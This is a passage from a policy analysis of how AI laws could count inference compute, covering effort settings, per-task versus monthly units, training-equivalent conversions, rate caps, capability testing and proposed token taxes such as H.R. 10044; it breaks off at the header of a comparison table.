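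Claude Opus 5 defaults to high effort and Opus 5.5 to medium, so a company that switches from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 without choosing a level moves from high to medium. The same label can also mean different things. Anthropic calibrated the levels of Sonnet 5.5 differently from those of Sonnet 5. OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many companies' models, converts the labels for some models into shares of a request's output limit, about 20% for low effort and 80% for high. If a legislator wrote "high effort" into a rule, each provider would decide what it meant.

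Customers can set a firm limit on the output of one call, but this doesn't limit the total output of a task. An agent with a limit of 20,000 output tokens per call can still write 6 million tokens in 300 calls.

Some services automatically route each query to one of several models, which makes the total harder to predict. With Fable 5.2, many queries that Anthropic's safeguards flag as risky go to a less capable model, either Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 depending on the subject. If a provider routed the ordinary query from the illustrative model to one with 20 billion active parameters, the total would fall from 3 × 10^14 to 6 × 10^13 FLOP. The provider therefore needs to record which model ran, and to record both if the first had already started work.

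An agent's token use varies even when the model and the task stay the same. Bai and colleagues found that, of four runs, the one using the most tokens typically used about twice as many as the one using the fewest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. Human experts' ratings of difficulty were a poor guide to token use. About 7% of the repairs rated as taking a programmer under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average repair rated at over an hour. When the researchers asked the models to predict their own token use, the predictions were consistently too low, and their correlation with actual use never exceeded 0.39.

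A trial run gives a better estimate of a task's cost. When Smékal predicted the cost of a new task from four earlier ones, the typical error was 161%. One run at low effort, costing 11 cents, cut that to 36%. Even then, a customer would have had to budget 1.9 times the prediction to be 90% sure of covering the cost. The cost also depended on the customer's wording, rising by about 30% when a detailed task description was cut to a short account of the problem.

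A provider therefore can't calculate an agent's compute in advance the way a developer can for a training run. A rule on serving would have to rely on measuring the compute afterwards or on a limit that stops the agent partway through.

### What higher effort costs and what it buys

Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, measured GPT-6 Astra in September on its general index of AI tests. The average cost per task rose from $0.82 at low effort to $3.26 at maximum effort. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra wrote 27,000 output tokens per task, while Claude Fable 5.1 wrote 78,000 and got the same score. A newer page from the firm lists GPT-6 Astra at $6.24 per task with the same effort setting and list price, presumably because the tests had changed. Such figures are useful for comparing settings within one test, but they can't be used to set a standard number of tokens for an effort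 level.

Smékal found a similar range for Kimi K3, from about $0.12 per run at low effort to $0.56 at the maximum. The extra spending improved results little, since the agent solved four of the five tasks at least 98% of the time across all settings.

Harder tests leave more room for improvement. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the model has to infer by playing. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports results with two harnesses, the programs that connect a model to a test. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The other, which ARC Prize calls the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between calls.

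| Effort | Standard harness: score | Total cost | Provider adapter: score | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

With the standard harness, maximum effort scored more than three times as high as low effort and cost about a third less, probably because a model that reasons more before each move needs fewer moves, and so fewer calls. The harness mattered more than the effort setting. Low effort with the provider adapter scored 35 percentage points higher than the best result with the standard harness, and cost less.

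Higher spending doesn't always mean more useful work. In the tests by Bai and colleagues, accuracy rose a little between the cheapest run of a task and the next cheapest, then levelled off. In the most expensive runs, the agents often reopened and re-edited the same files. Anthropic similarly advises that, with Fable 5.2, high effort gives most of the gain and maximum effort often adds only a little more.

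### The call, the task, the user and the month

A call is the easiest unit to record because the provider already produces a usage record for each one, but it is a poor unit for a threshold. In the agent task, each of the 300 calls takes about 1.1 × 10^16 FLOP, including attention. A single question about a 100,000-token document takes 3.7 × 10^16 FLOP if the document isn't cached. A threshold of 2 × 10^16 FLOP per call would cover the question but not the agent, which uses about 90 times as much compute in total. Caparelli Piochi proposes that providers declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set for one call. That would help an evaluator choose test settings, but the ARC-AGI-3 results suggest it would be a bad proxy for total compute, since the setting with the most reasoning was also the cheapest overall.

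Counting by task comes closer to what the customer is buying. CloudZero, which sells software for tracking cloud costs, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, urged buyers to judge the price per completed task instead of the price per token. But it is hard to decide where a task begins and ends. A rule could define a task as everything an agent and its subagents do between a person's instruction and the agent's final reply. It would still need another test for agents that run on a schedule without instructions, and for users who split one job into ten. It should also count failed tasks, because Bai and colleagues found that models generally used more tokens on repairs that none of them could solve.

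Providers already measure use per person for their own purposes. OpenAI, for example, applies five-hour and weekly limits to some paid ChatGPT plans. In a law, however, "user" could mean one hobbyist or a company whose product serves a million people through a single account. Counting per user also requires the provider to link each person's activity over time, which a monthly total for the whole service would not require.

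A monthly total is the most practical unit for a charge, as well as the simplest way to handle shared caches. Splitting a task into smaller calls doesn't change the total, and random differences between runs largely cancel out. A monthly total would be much less useful for a safety duty concerned with what one very long run can achieve, because a single task of 10^18 FLOP is too small to notice in a large service's total. The task is the better unit for that purpose, even though its boundaries are unclear.

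### When one company's agent calls another's model

Suppose a software company runs the 300-call agent but sends 200 of the calls to one provider's model and 100 to another's. If both models are the size of the illustrative one, the first provider uses 8 × 10^17 FLOP and the second 4 × 10^17, leaving out attention. Neither provider would see a task that crosses a threshold of 10^18 FLOP per task. The software company knows that the calls belong together, but it can't calculate the FLOP without knowing how many active parameters each model has.

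No enacted law counts serving compute, so none specifies which company would be responsible for it. It would be sensible for the company that runs the model to report the compute, and for the company that controls the agent to report which calls make up a task. If both reported all the compute, it would be counted twice. A company that runs an open model on its own chips would have both duties. A provider could include a FLOP figure in the usage record it returns with each call, but customers could then estimate the model's size, which many developers keep secret.

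Resellers also complicate the records. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the cloud company sends the invoice. Anthropic also sells direct access through the Amazon and Microsoft marketplaces, where the bill shows a single line of "Claude Consumption Units" at one cent each. Anthropic applies negotiated discounts by reporting fewer units, so a customer with a 20% discount would show 20% fewer units than a customer who used the same tokens at full price. A rule that relied on these invoices would most undercount the usage of customers with the largest discounts, who are probably the largest customers. Anthropic still has the detailed token records in its system, so the reporting duty should fall on whichever company holds those records.

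## Setting a threshold that takes inference into account

The illustrative model uses about 17 times as much compute on a question when it reasons at length, and about 220 times as much when it also makes 16 attempts. If this extra compute makes it as capable as a model with far more training, a threshold that counts only training compute will put two models that pose much the same risk on opposite sides. The size of this problem depends on how much training compute inference can replace, which researchers have estimated only roughly.

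### How much training inference can replace

The most cited estimates come from *Trading off compute in training and inference*, a 2023 Epoch AI study by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson. The two researchers fitted curves to published results and to their own tests of programs that play the board game Hex, then looked for combinations of training and inference compute that gave the same performance.

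A Hex program can make up for less training by searching more moves ahead, which uses more inference. For weak programs, about 40 times as much inference made up for a tenfold cut in training. Near perfect play, only 13 times as much inference made up for a 40-fold cut. At perfect play, this trade-off disappeared.

The study also used results from AlphaCode, a model that solves programming problems by making many attempts. When the model could submit only ten of its attempts, extra attempts eventually stopped helping, and 28 times as much inference replaced at most ten times as much training. According to the fitted curve, a million times as much inference could replace 10,000 times as much training if a checker could test every attempt. Villalobos and Atkinson had little confidence in the second result because they had extended the curve over twice the range of the data, and because scores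 on easier mathematics problems had levelled off.

The table gives their general expectations for models of GPT-4's generation.

| Kind of task | Extra inference | Cut in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks, except those that need specific facts or skills | 10 to 100 times | About 10 times |
| Tasks that involve steps of reasoning or divide into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
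| Code and formal proofs, where checking is cheap | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

The study predates reasoning models, and there was too little data to measure the effect of a model writing out its intermediate steps. Ruiloba Portilla fills part of that gap with public test results up to 2026, grouped by the model's estimated training compute and the number of tokens it wrote. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the best models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla describes this as roughly 25 times the inference for a tenfold saving in training, but the two token counts differ by a factor of only 14.

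Even 14 may be too high, because a smaller model uses less compute per token. Developers commonly increase a model's parameters and training data together, so a model trained with a tenth of the compute would have about a third of the parameters. Generating 14 times as many tokens would then take only about 4.5 times as much compute. Real models often depart from that pattern, and the training figures for most closed models are estimates by outsiders.

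The rate also depends on the task. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, gpt-oss-120b gained about five times as much per extra token as the smaller gpt-oss-20b. On some easier tests, the smaller model gained as much or more. A single exchange rate in a statute would therefore be wrong for many of the tasks it covered.

Ord says that in most of these results, ten times as much inference has the same effect as 3 to 10 times as much pre-training. The comparison with reinforcement learning described earlier, where 100 times the inference matched 10,000 times the training, has weaker support because, as Epoch AI points out, it relies on slopes estimated from a few points on charts whose compute axes have no numbers.

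### Where the gains level off

In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores levelled off as models used more tokens. This happened for models released in every half-year, though newer models generally levelled off at higher token counts. Ord likewise notes that gains often stop after a few tenfold increases in inference, and that developers need substantial research to go further. Developers have been doing that research, and OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. However, the extra attempts on the ARC-AGI puzzles described earlier brought only a modest improvement.

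Ord worries about a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times more inference and performs like one trained with 10^27. Ruiloba Portilla thinks the data somewhat weaken this case, because models with more training scored higher at any token budget, and each level of training seems to have a maximum score that extra tokens can't raise. This is reasonable evidence about one long chain of reasoning, but it doesn't cover repeated attempts with a checker, where the 2023 study found the largest savings.

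A developer could avoid a threshold by training a model with less compute than the threshold and using more inference to make up for the lost performance. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, doubt that this would often be worthwhile, since it makes every answer more expensive. They are probably right about mass-market services, but someone who wants only a few very good answers can afford to spend many times more on each. Ord notes that some misuse, such as seeking help with a chemical or biological weapon, needs high performance on only a small number of tasks.

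### What a training threshold can still do

Critics of training thresholds had anticipated the problem. Pistillo and Villalobos quote Sara Hooker's argument that thresholds don't account for inference techniques that can make a model much more dangerous. They also quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who argues that a threshold encourages developers to stay below it without making their models safer.

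Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues more broadly that frontier AI laws are based on the assumption that progress comes from ever larger pre-training runs, which only a few companies can afford and regulators can anticipate. If progress comes from other sources, more companies may reach the frontier, and by more routes. Caputo also thinks the EU's 10^25 threshold will matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because the Commission can't examine every model and needs a cutoff. The Act's rules cover models, but the risk may increasingly come from systems and agents built around them.

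Caputo's forecast rested partly on reports that developers were running out of training text. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published curves showing that their pre-training loss, a measure of a model's error in predicting text, has fallen over time, so pre-training has continued to improve models. Caputo was more accurate about compute. Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations.

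Defenders of compute thresholds mostly make more modest claims for them than critics suppose. Pistillo and colleagues call them imperfect but among the best options available for finding models that need further scrutiny. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written soon after the 2024 veto of SB 1047, defends a two-stage system in which compute serves only as the initial filter, as Heim and Koessler described, and restrictions depend on test results. Ansari, who favours new rules on inference, also accepts a training threshold as a first screen.

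Much of this disagreement stems from different views of what the threshold is for. If it is meant to pick out the most advanced models, it still works fairly well, because the models with the most training can use extra inference too and tend to stay ahead. It is much less reliable as a marker of a fixed level of danger, because a model below the threshold may reach that level if it runs for long enough.

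### Adding inference to the training total

Simply adding inference compute to training compute would barely change the total, because a reasoning query on the illustrative model takes 5.1 × 10^15 FLOP, less than a billionth of the 1.2 × 10^25 used to train it. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore propose converting the extra inference into the training compute it replaces. A model would cross the threshold if its actual training compute plus this converted amount exceeded it.

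The method needs a baseline for normal inference, and the one they give doesn't work as written. They define inference compute as the amount used for each request, but their normal level for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP is 10^11 FLOP, which is the amount for one token. The 2023 study that their exchange rates come from also used "a single inference" to mean one token.

The mistake would put a model of that size above the EU threshold for answering a short question without any reasoning. An ordinary 1,500-token query takes about 1.5 × 10^14 FLOP, or 1,500 times the stated baseline. At the paper's exchange rate, that counts as at least 100 times as much training, which would put the model at 10^26 FLOP. The paper's example contains a similar error, describing an increase in inference from 10^11 to 10^15 FLOP as a thousandfold when it is ten-thousandfold.

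A better baseline is the ordinary query to the same model. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, an earlier version of his analysis, offers a rule of thumb for the conversion:

Equivalent training compute = training compute × (inference multiple)^0.7

Under this formula, increasing inference tenfold is equivalent to increasing training about fivefold. The table applies the formula and the two ends of Ord's later range to the illustrative model.

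| How the model answers | Inference multiple | If 10× inference is worth 3.2× training | If worth 5× | If worth 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary query | 1 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 16 attempts, no reasoning | 6 | 2.9 × 10^25 | 4.2 × 10^25 | 7.2 × 10^25 |
| Long reasoning | 17 | 4.9 × 10^25 | 8.7 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^26 |
| 16 attempts with reasoning | 220 | 1.8 × 10^26 | 5.2 × 10^26 | 2.6 × 10^27 |

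With long reasoning, whether the model exceeds the American threshold of 10^26 operations depends on the exchange rate, and the evidence isn't enough to determine which rate is right. The formula also has no ceiling, so it would keep adding gains long after the model had stopped improving.

Ord raises a more basic objection. He argues that current thresholds regulate dangerous objects, whereas a threshold that included inference would depend on how someone uses the object. An exempt model could become covered because one customer raised the effort setting.

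A legislator could answer this by counting the most inference the provider sells for one task, which is a feature of the product. That works tolerably for a closed service but fails for an open model, since anyone who downloads it can run it for as long as they like. It also misses the repeated attempts that customers make with their own programs. Conversion is more useful for deciding where to put a threshold than for deciding whether a particular model has crossed it.

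### A lower threshold for models that reason at length

Ord suggests keeping 10^26 FLOP of pre-training as the general threshold and adding a lower one, such as 10^24, for models whose post-training prepares them for heavy use of inference. The developer would know before release which threshold applied, and no one would have to monitor customers. Ord acknowledges that this would make the rule more complicated and its boundary less clear.

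The boundary has become less clear since then because leading developers now sell models with adjustable reasoning as their standard products. The exception would therefore cover most of the models a regulator cares about. A legislator might as well lower the threshold for everyone, perhaps letting a developer show that its model gains little from extra tokens.

How far to lower the threshold depends on how much extra inference models are expected to use. By Ord's formula, a threshold ten times lower makes sense if models can make good use of about 27 times the ordinary amount of inference, which is not far above the 17-fold increase in the reasoning example. For a threshold a hundred times lower, the figure is about 700 times. That is plausible for repeated attempts at problems with checkable answers, but well beyond an ordinary reasoning mode. On this evidence, 10^25 is easier to defend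 than 10^24 as a replacement for 10^26, and the EU already uses 10^25.

The lower figure would also cover many more developers. Around the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 20 organisations with models above 10^25 FLOP and fewer than 40 with models above 10^24. Both numbers have surely risen, and Kumar and Manning's forecast of 103 to 306 models by the end of 2028 counts only those above 10^25. Covering more developers might be acceptable if they only had to notify a regulator and run some tests, but also requiring a yearly audit of each one would be a heavy burden.

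The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, would go much further. As Ruiloba Portilla describes it, MIRI's proposed international agreement would require approval for training runs above 10^22 FLOP and ban those above 10^24. Epoch AI estimates that gpt-oss-120b, an open model that anyone can download, took about 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the agreement would have banned its training.

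MIRI also proposes to prohibit post-training that uses more than 10^23 FLOP. This would address inference indirectly, by limiting the stage in which a model learns to reason at length. The reinforcement learning in the earlier worked example used 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, 48 times the limit.

### Capping the rate of computation

A rule could instead limit how fast an AI system computes while it runs. Anthony Aguirre proposes this in "How to not build AGI", a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, published by the Future of Life Institute. He wants governments to prevent both artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence.

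Aguirre proposes hard caps of 10^27 FLOP on the total compute behind any AI output and 10^20 FLOP/s on the rate of computation for outputs. Companies would have to report models above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s. About 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at peak speed reach 10^18 FLOP/s, so the rate cap corresponds to about 100,000 of them.

Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* define the rate as the compute used to produce the next output, divided by the time since the previous output. For a model running steadily, this is roughly the speed of the whole cluster doing the inference. The limit on total compute counts more than any current law does, because it includes the training compute of every model whose output helped produce the result. A student model's total would therefore include its teacher's training compute, which the EU leaves out.

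At 10^20 FLOP/s, the illustrative model could process 500 million tokens a second, enough for 5 million copies each generating 100 tokens a second. This limit is far above what one user's agent needs, since even a thousand subagents running at that speed would use only 0.02% of it.

A large public service could come much closer to the cap. A billion ordinary queries a day average 3.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which is over the reporting level and 3.5% of the cap. A billion reasoning queries a day average 5.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s, more than half the cap. But these queries come from separate conversations with different people, whereas Aguirre is concerned about a single system that improves itself out of control. Such a rule should specify whether it limits a cluster or a group of copies working together. Limiting the cluster is much easier to enforce, because a regulator only needs to know how many chips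 are connected, but it would also restrict popular services that do nothing unusual.

A rate cap alone would not stop a patient user, who could run a slower system for longer. The total limit prevents this if each output builds on earlier ones. A system running at the maximum rate would use up 10^27 FLOP in 116 days.

Aguirre concedes that the caps would become outdated. Chips get cheaper, so smaller clusters would reach the limit, and better algorithms could make an even lower limit necessary or make compute irrelevant. His proposed international agency could lower or raise the limits in response, but it would have to do so often. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. At that pace, the largest use would reach a cap set at a hundred times its current level in about three years.

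These caps are meant to prohibit a technology, and they need international agreement to work. A rate has a narrower use as a trigger for ordinary safety duties. *Keep the Future Human* would let developers avoid the strictest liability if they stayed at or below a tenth of each cap. A company could show this with credible estimates of its training compute and highest inference rate.

### A threshold on total serving compute

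A threshold could instead apply to the total compute a service uses to answer its customers. At a billion ordinary queries a day, the illustrative model uses 3 × 10^23 FLOP a day and passes 10^25 FLOP in about 33 days. If every query involves long reasoning, it passes the same total in about two days.

On day 33, the model behind the ordinary service has the same parameters and gives the same kinds of answer as it did on the first day. Any dangerous ability it has was there from the start. A model with a fifth of the active parameters would reach the total just as fast with 5 billion queries a day, even if it were much less capable.

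A second service might have the illustrative model carry out one 300-call agent task a day for each of 10,000 specialists. With attention included, it would use 3.4 × 10^22 FLOP a day and take 294 days to reach 10^25. Each task uses about 11,000 times as much compute as an ordinary query, yet the chat service would come under the rule almost nine months sooner. The total is close to useless for a duty concerned with what a model can do, because it mostly measures popularity.

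A monthly limit would prevent services from crossing the threshold just by running for long enough, but it would still rank them by their number of customers. A regulator that wants to know how many people a service reaches can ask for that number directly, as the EU does.

### When total use matters to risk

Some risks grow with total use. If one answer in a hundred million helps someone commit a serious crime, a billion queries a day produce ten such answers daily. Outages and errors also matter more when many people depend on the same model. User numbers measure these risks about as well as FLOP would, and are easier to collect.

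Compute is more informative when AI systems do the work of people. In Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, doubling inference compute runs twice as many copies of a model and doubles the output. Ord similarly argues that if each copy needs 100 times as much inference to perform well, a company with a fixed number of chips can use the model for only 1% as many tasks, which slows its effect on the world.

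This matters most inside AI companies, where copies of a model may be helping to build the next one. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes that developers publish how much of their research is done by AI, how well people oversee the AI agents, and how they divide their compute.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose limiting how much of its compute a company can use for research that makes models more capable. The company would classify all its chip time by use, including serving customers, safety monitoring and capabilities research. Inference would count as capabilities research if it supported that research internally, or if it produced answers to customers that the company later used for training. In their example, the limit cuts capabilities research from 66% of compute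 to 20%, and serving customers takes 51% under the limit. The rule wouldn't restrict how many customers a company could serve, so it wouldn't penalise a company for having a popular service.

Dean and Larsen admit that capabilities research is hard to define precisely. A limit on its share of compute also allows the absolute amount to keep growing. If a company's total compute grew 2.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI reports for compute capacity as a whole, then after a cut from 66% to 20%, the amount used for capabilities research would return to its earlier level in about 15 months. Even so, separating inference by purpose tracks the risk much more closely than a total that counts research agents and homework help together.

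### Testing capabilities directly

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked whether a threshold should depend on the cost and number of computations or on a system's actual risks. Ord suggests relying more on tests of what a model can do, provided the testers allow for large amounts of inference. The EU could do this under its existing Act, because the Commission can designate a model based on its capabilities, and the EU's code of practice already requires developers to take inference compute into account. California's SB 53 doesn't include a power to designate models based on their capabilities.

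The main argument against replacing compute thresholds altogether is the burden of testing every new model. Transformer argues that this would mean thousands of evaluations of models that are very unlikely to be dangerous, and that many start-ups couldn't afford them. Tests also come too late to trigger precautions during training, as Heim and Koessler argued.

Using heavy inference adds little to the burden of testing. A test of 1,000 questions, with long reasoning and 16 attempts at each, takes the illustrative model about 6.6 × 10^19 FLOP, or roughly five-millionths of its training compute. A thousand agent tasks of 300 calls each take 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.03% of training compute. The expensive parts are designing good tests and paying experts to judge the results.

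Testers still have to decide how much inference is enough. A regulator could badly misjudge a model from a single result. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, for example, ranged from 17.5% to 99.9%. One sensible rule would require testers to keep increasing the inference budget until the score stops rising, and to try more than one harness. This is feasible for many tests because scores level off in the data. Generous budgets also let evaluators preview abilities that will later become cheap enough for wide use, as Epoch AI's 2023 study noted.

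OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a measure between compute and capability. Companies would adopt "common limits" based on pre-training loss and other measurements, and would not pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss figures in response. Loss reflects better algorithms, which a FLOP count does not. But Kaplan points out that loss leaves out whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. It also can't reflect how long a model reasons in use, so a loss threshold would fail to account for inference, as a pre-training compute threshold does.

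The two-stage design works best for safety duties. A training-compute threshold, probably nearer 10^25 than 10^26, would select which models to test, and tests with large inference budgets would determine each developer's duties. The regulator would also need the power to order tests of models below the threshold, because the threshold will miss some that need testing.

### Regulating the company

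A rule could also apply to developers based on their size or spending. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats choosing a threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what a regulator can measure. Its examples include the $100 million training-cost threshold in SB 1047. Spending is easy to measure because companies already keep accounts.

Transformer objects that spending and user numbers are even worse indicators of a model's performance than training compute, and that regulators can often measure them only after release. Both points are fair if the aim is to pick out individual models. They matter less for duties that fall on the company, such as having a safety framework or protecting whistleblowers, because a company that spent heavily on AI last year will probably do so again.

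Inference strengthens the case for regulating the company. Ord worries that developers will use large amounts of inference internally to improve models that outsiders never see, while the EU's duties depend on placing a model on the market. He suggests this may support Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate the developer as an entity. A test based on total spending on AI development would include synthetic data, rollouts, failed runs and internal agents without anyone having to decide which count as training. It would also cover a developer whose best models all stay under 10^26 operations, unlike California's current test, which combines compute and revenue.

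A company test has the opposite weakness to a model test. A small firm could download a strong open model, run it at hundreds of times the ordinary amount of inference on a few dangerous tasks, and never come near a spending threshold. Any duty on that firm would be hard to apply in time. The better opportunity is before release, when the original developer can test the model with the same amount of inference, because it can't recall the parameters afterward.

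## Defining a tax on tokens

A token tax needs more exact definitions than a safety threshold, because every token a provider counts can change what it owes. A legislature has to decide which tokens count, whether to tax their number or value, who pays, what to exempt, and which uses fall within its territory. Proposals so far differ on nearly all of these choices.

The Tax Foundation reports that the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood have advocated taxes on "token generation". Bill Gates has called for a tax on tokens and robots, and Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, told reporters that his company would be willing to pay 10% on its token use. In August 2026, Representative Greg Casar put a version of a token tax into a bill.

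### The bill in Congress

Casar introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, H.R. 10044, on 6 August with Representatives Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs. The official record, U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), lists the bill's first purpose as taxing "artificial intelligence token usage". The money would pay for grants to create jobs.

Each year a company would pay the larger of two amounts, according to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by a service that tracks legislation. The first is 2% of the fair market value of the tokens processed. The second is 3% of what the company receives for AI services, plus certain transactions with related companies.

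These starting rates apply while U-4, a measure of unemployment, is at or below 5%. U-4 includes people who want a job but have stopped looking because they think there is none for them. Both rates rise as U-4 rises above 5%, whatever the cause, so an ordinary recession would also raise the tax.

Suppose a company processes tokens worth $10 billion in a year and has $8 billion in AI revenue. The token amount is $200 million and the revenue amount is $240 million, so the company owes the larger amount, $240 million. At the starting rates, the token amount is larger only when the tokens are worth more than 1.5 times the revenue, or more than $12 billion for this company.

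The token amount could exceed the revenue amount if the company gave large discounts or gave a lot away. If "fair market value" means the list price, an average discount of more than a third is enough. Some subscriptions would count as discounts this large. A customer who pays $200 a month and uses tokens with a list price of $1,000 adds $20 to the token amount and $6 to the revenue amount. If fair market value means the price the customer actually paid, the two bases are the same for everything the company sells, so the 3% rate always gives the larger figure.

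Because a company owes the larger of two annual totals, a free service can add nothing to its bill if it has enough paid sales. For example, suppose a company sells $8 billion of tokens at list price and also runs a free chat service that uses tokens worth $3 billion. The token amount is $220 million, which is below the $240 million on revenue, so the free service doesn't raise the bill. A company that ran only the free service and had no revenue yet would owe $60 million, if the tax covered it at all.

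The tax would apply to transactions from one year after enactment. The bill was still in committee when PRIA summarised it. Like the other bills in this Congress, it will lapse on 3 January 2027 if it has not passed.

### Which tokens count

Accounts of H.R. 10044 use different verbs to describe the tokens it taxes. PRIA refers to tokens "processed", but the press release from Rep. Greg Casar's office, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), refers to tokens that companies "sell". The difference matters because a provider's models process many tokens that nobody buys. The table shows how each verb would work in a statute without further definitions.

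| Tokens | "Sold" | "Processed" |
|---|---|---|
| Paid prompts and visible answers | Count | Count |
| Hidden reasoning that the customer pays for | Counts | Counts |
| Cached input | Counts if billed | Unclear |
| Free use | Left out | Counts |
| Draft tokens that the main model rejects | Left out | Count |
| The developer's own research agents | Left out | Count |
| Training text and rollouts | Left out | Count on a literal reading |

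Hidden reasoning is the easiest of the difficult cases for now. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all bill for it, so either word covers it. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), a conference paper that argues for more research on token taxes, raises a concern about reasoning tokens that add to usage without appearing on the customer's bill. That would become a problem if a provider moved to a fixed price per answer, because it would then be selling answers, and the reasoning behind them would have no separate price.

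Including training could greatly increase the revenue from a tax on tokens processed. The illustrative model read 20 trillion tokens in pre-training. At 50 cents per million tokens, the tax on those would be $10 million, compared with about $18 million for a year of serving 100 million users who each draw 1,000 tokens a day. To tax training tokens by value, the Treasury would first have to find a market price for them, and none exists.

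Irwin and colleagues avoid most of this by taxing only inference tokens, and only at the point of sale. Generating rollouts is also inference, so without the point-of-sale condition the tax would cover the 6 trillion rollout tokens in the earlier worked example.

Cached input needs its own rule because agents send so much of it. The 300-call agent task costs about $73 at the prices of Claude Fable 5.2, so a 2% tax would be $1.46. If the tax authority valued the 30 million cached tokens at the price of fresh input, it would value the same task at $307 and the tax would be $6.14. A statute that taxes value should therefore value each kind of token at its own price.

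### Number or value

Mark Cuban, an investor and television personality, has proposed a federal charge of under 50 cents per million tokens. A plan for California from Tom Steyer, an investor and Democratic politician, would also charge by the token. If every token were taxed at 50 cents per million, the tax would be $0.00075 on an ordinary query of 1,500 tokens and $0.01075 on a reasoning query of 21,500 tokens.

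Those amounts are tiny, but a query to a cheap model also costs very little. The table shows the charge as a percentage of what the customer pays, using the list prices given earlier.

| Model | Ordinary query | With reasoning | Agent task, all tokens | Agent task, new tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.1% | 1.0% | 16% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.7% | 1.3% | 25% | 4.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 11% | 5.2% | 91% | 15% |
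| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 29% | 14% | 211% | 35% |

A flat charge per token is a higher percentage of the price for cheaper models. For an agent on Gemini 3.8 Flash, the tax would be more than twice what Google charges for the work. Most of that tax would fall on cached tokens, which Google sells at 7.5 cents per million and the government would tax at 50 cents. Exempting them would lower the rate to 35% of the price, still about 13 times the rate on GPT-6 Astra.

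Reasoning lowers the tax as a percentage of price because it adds output tokens, which cost five times as much as fresh input tokens on all four models but are taxed the same. A drafter who wanted to discourage long reasoning would instead be taxing it at a lower rate relative to price.

This pattern fits poorly with Cuban's own reasons for the tax. CryptoNewz's *Shark Tank Billionaire Mark Cuban Proposes Federal AI Token Tax* describes concern about energy as central to the plan. But a flat charge gives customers no tax reason to choose a smaller model that needs less arithmetic. It also narrows the relative price gap. The ordinary query costs 10.7 times as much on Fable 5.2 as on Gemini 3.8 Flash without the charge, and 8.5 times as much with it.

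Cuban estimated that the tax would bring in about $10 billion a year at first. At 50 cents per million tokens, raising that much would require taxing 20 quadrillion tokens a year, or about 55 trillion a day, and a lower rate would require more. The estimate depends heavily on whether cached tokens count. If all traffic were like the coding runs that Smékal measured, where 96% of tokens came from the cache, taxing only new tokens would cut the $10 billion to about $400 million. Real traffic is a mixture of uses, so the loss would be smaller.

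The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, objects that token prices have fallen about 200-fold a year for two years, so a fixed charge per token would become confiscatory, or would raise almost nothing if the government kept lowering it to match. Suppose a million tokens cost $10 today and the charge on them is 50 cents, or 5% of the price. After one 200-fold fall, they would cost 5 cents, and the charge would be ten times the price.

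The 200-fold figure probably describes the fall in the price of a fixed level of ability. It can't describe the list prices of leading models, which are still several dollars per million tokens. The objection still applies if prices fall much more slowly. If they halve every year, a fixed charge per token that starts at 5% of the price reaches 40% in three years.

Setting the tax as a percentage of the price avoids these problems. Irwin and colleagues propose a markup on the provider's billed token cost and give 10% as an example, so tokens that cost $1 would carry 10 cents of tax whichever model produced them. Osmonbekov reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that the government take 3% of the revenue from model usage and said that such a tax would not be in his economic interest. This tax would apply to revenue, so it would not require a definition of a token.

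The next table shows how each design applies to the same three requests if the customer pays Fable 5.2's list prices and nothing is exempt.

| Request | Price | 50 cents per million tokens | 2% of value | 3% of revenue | 10% markup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
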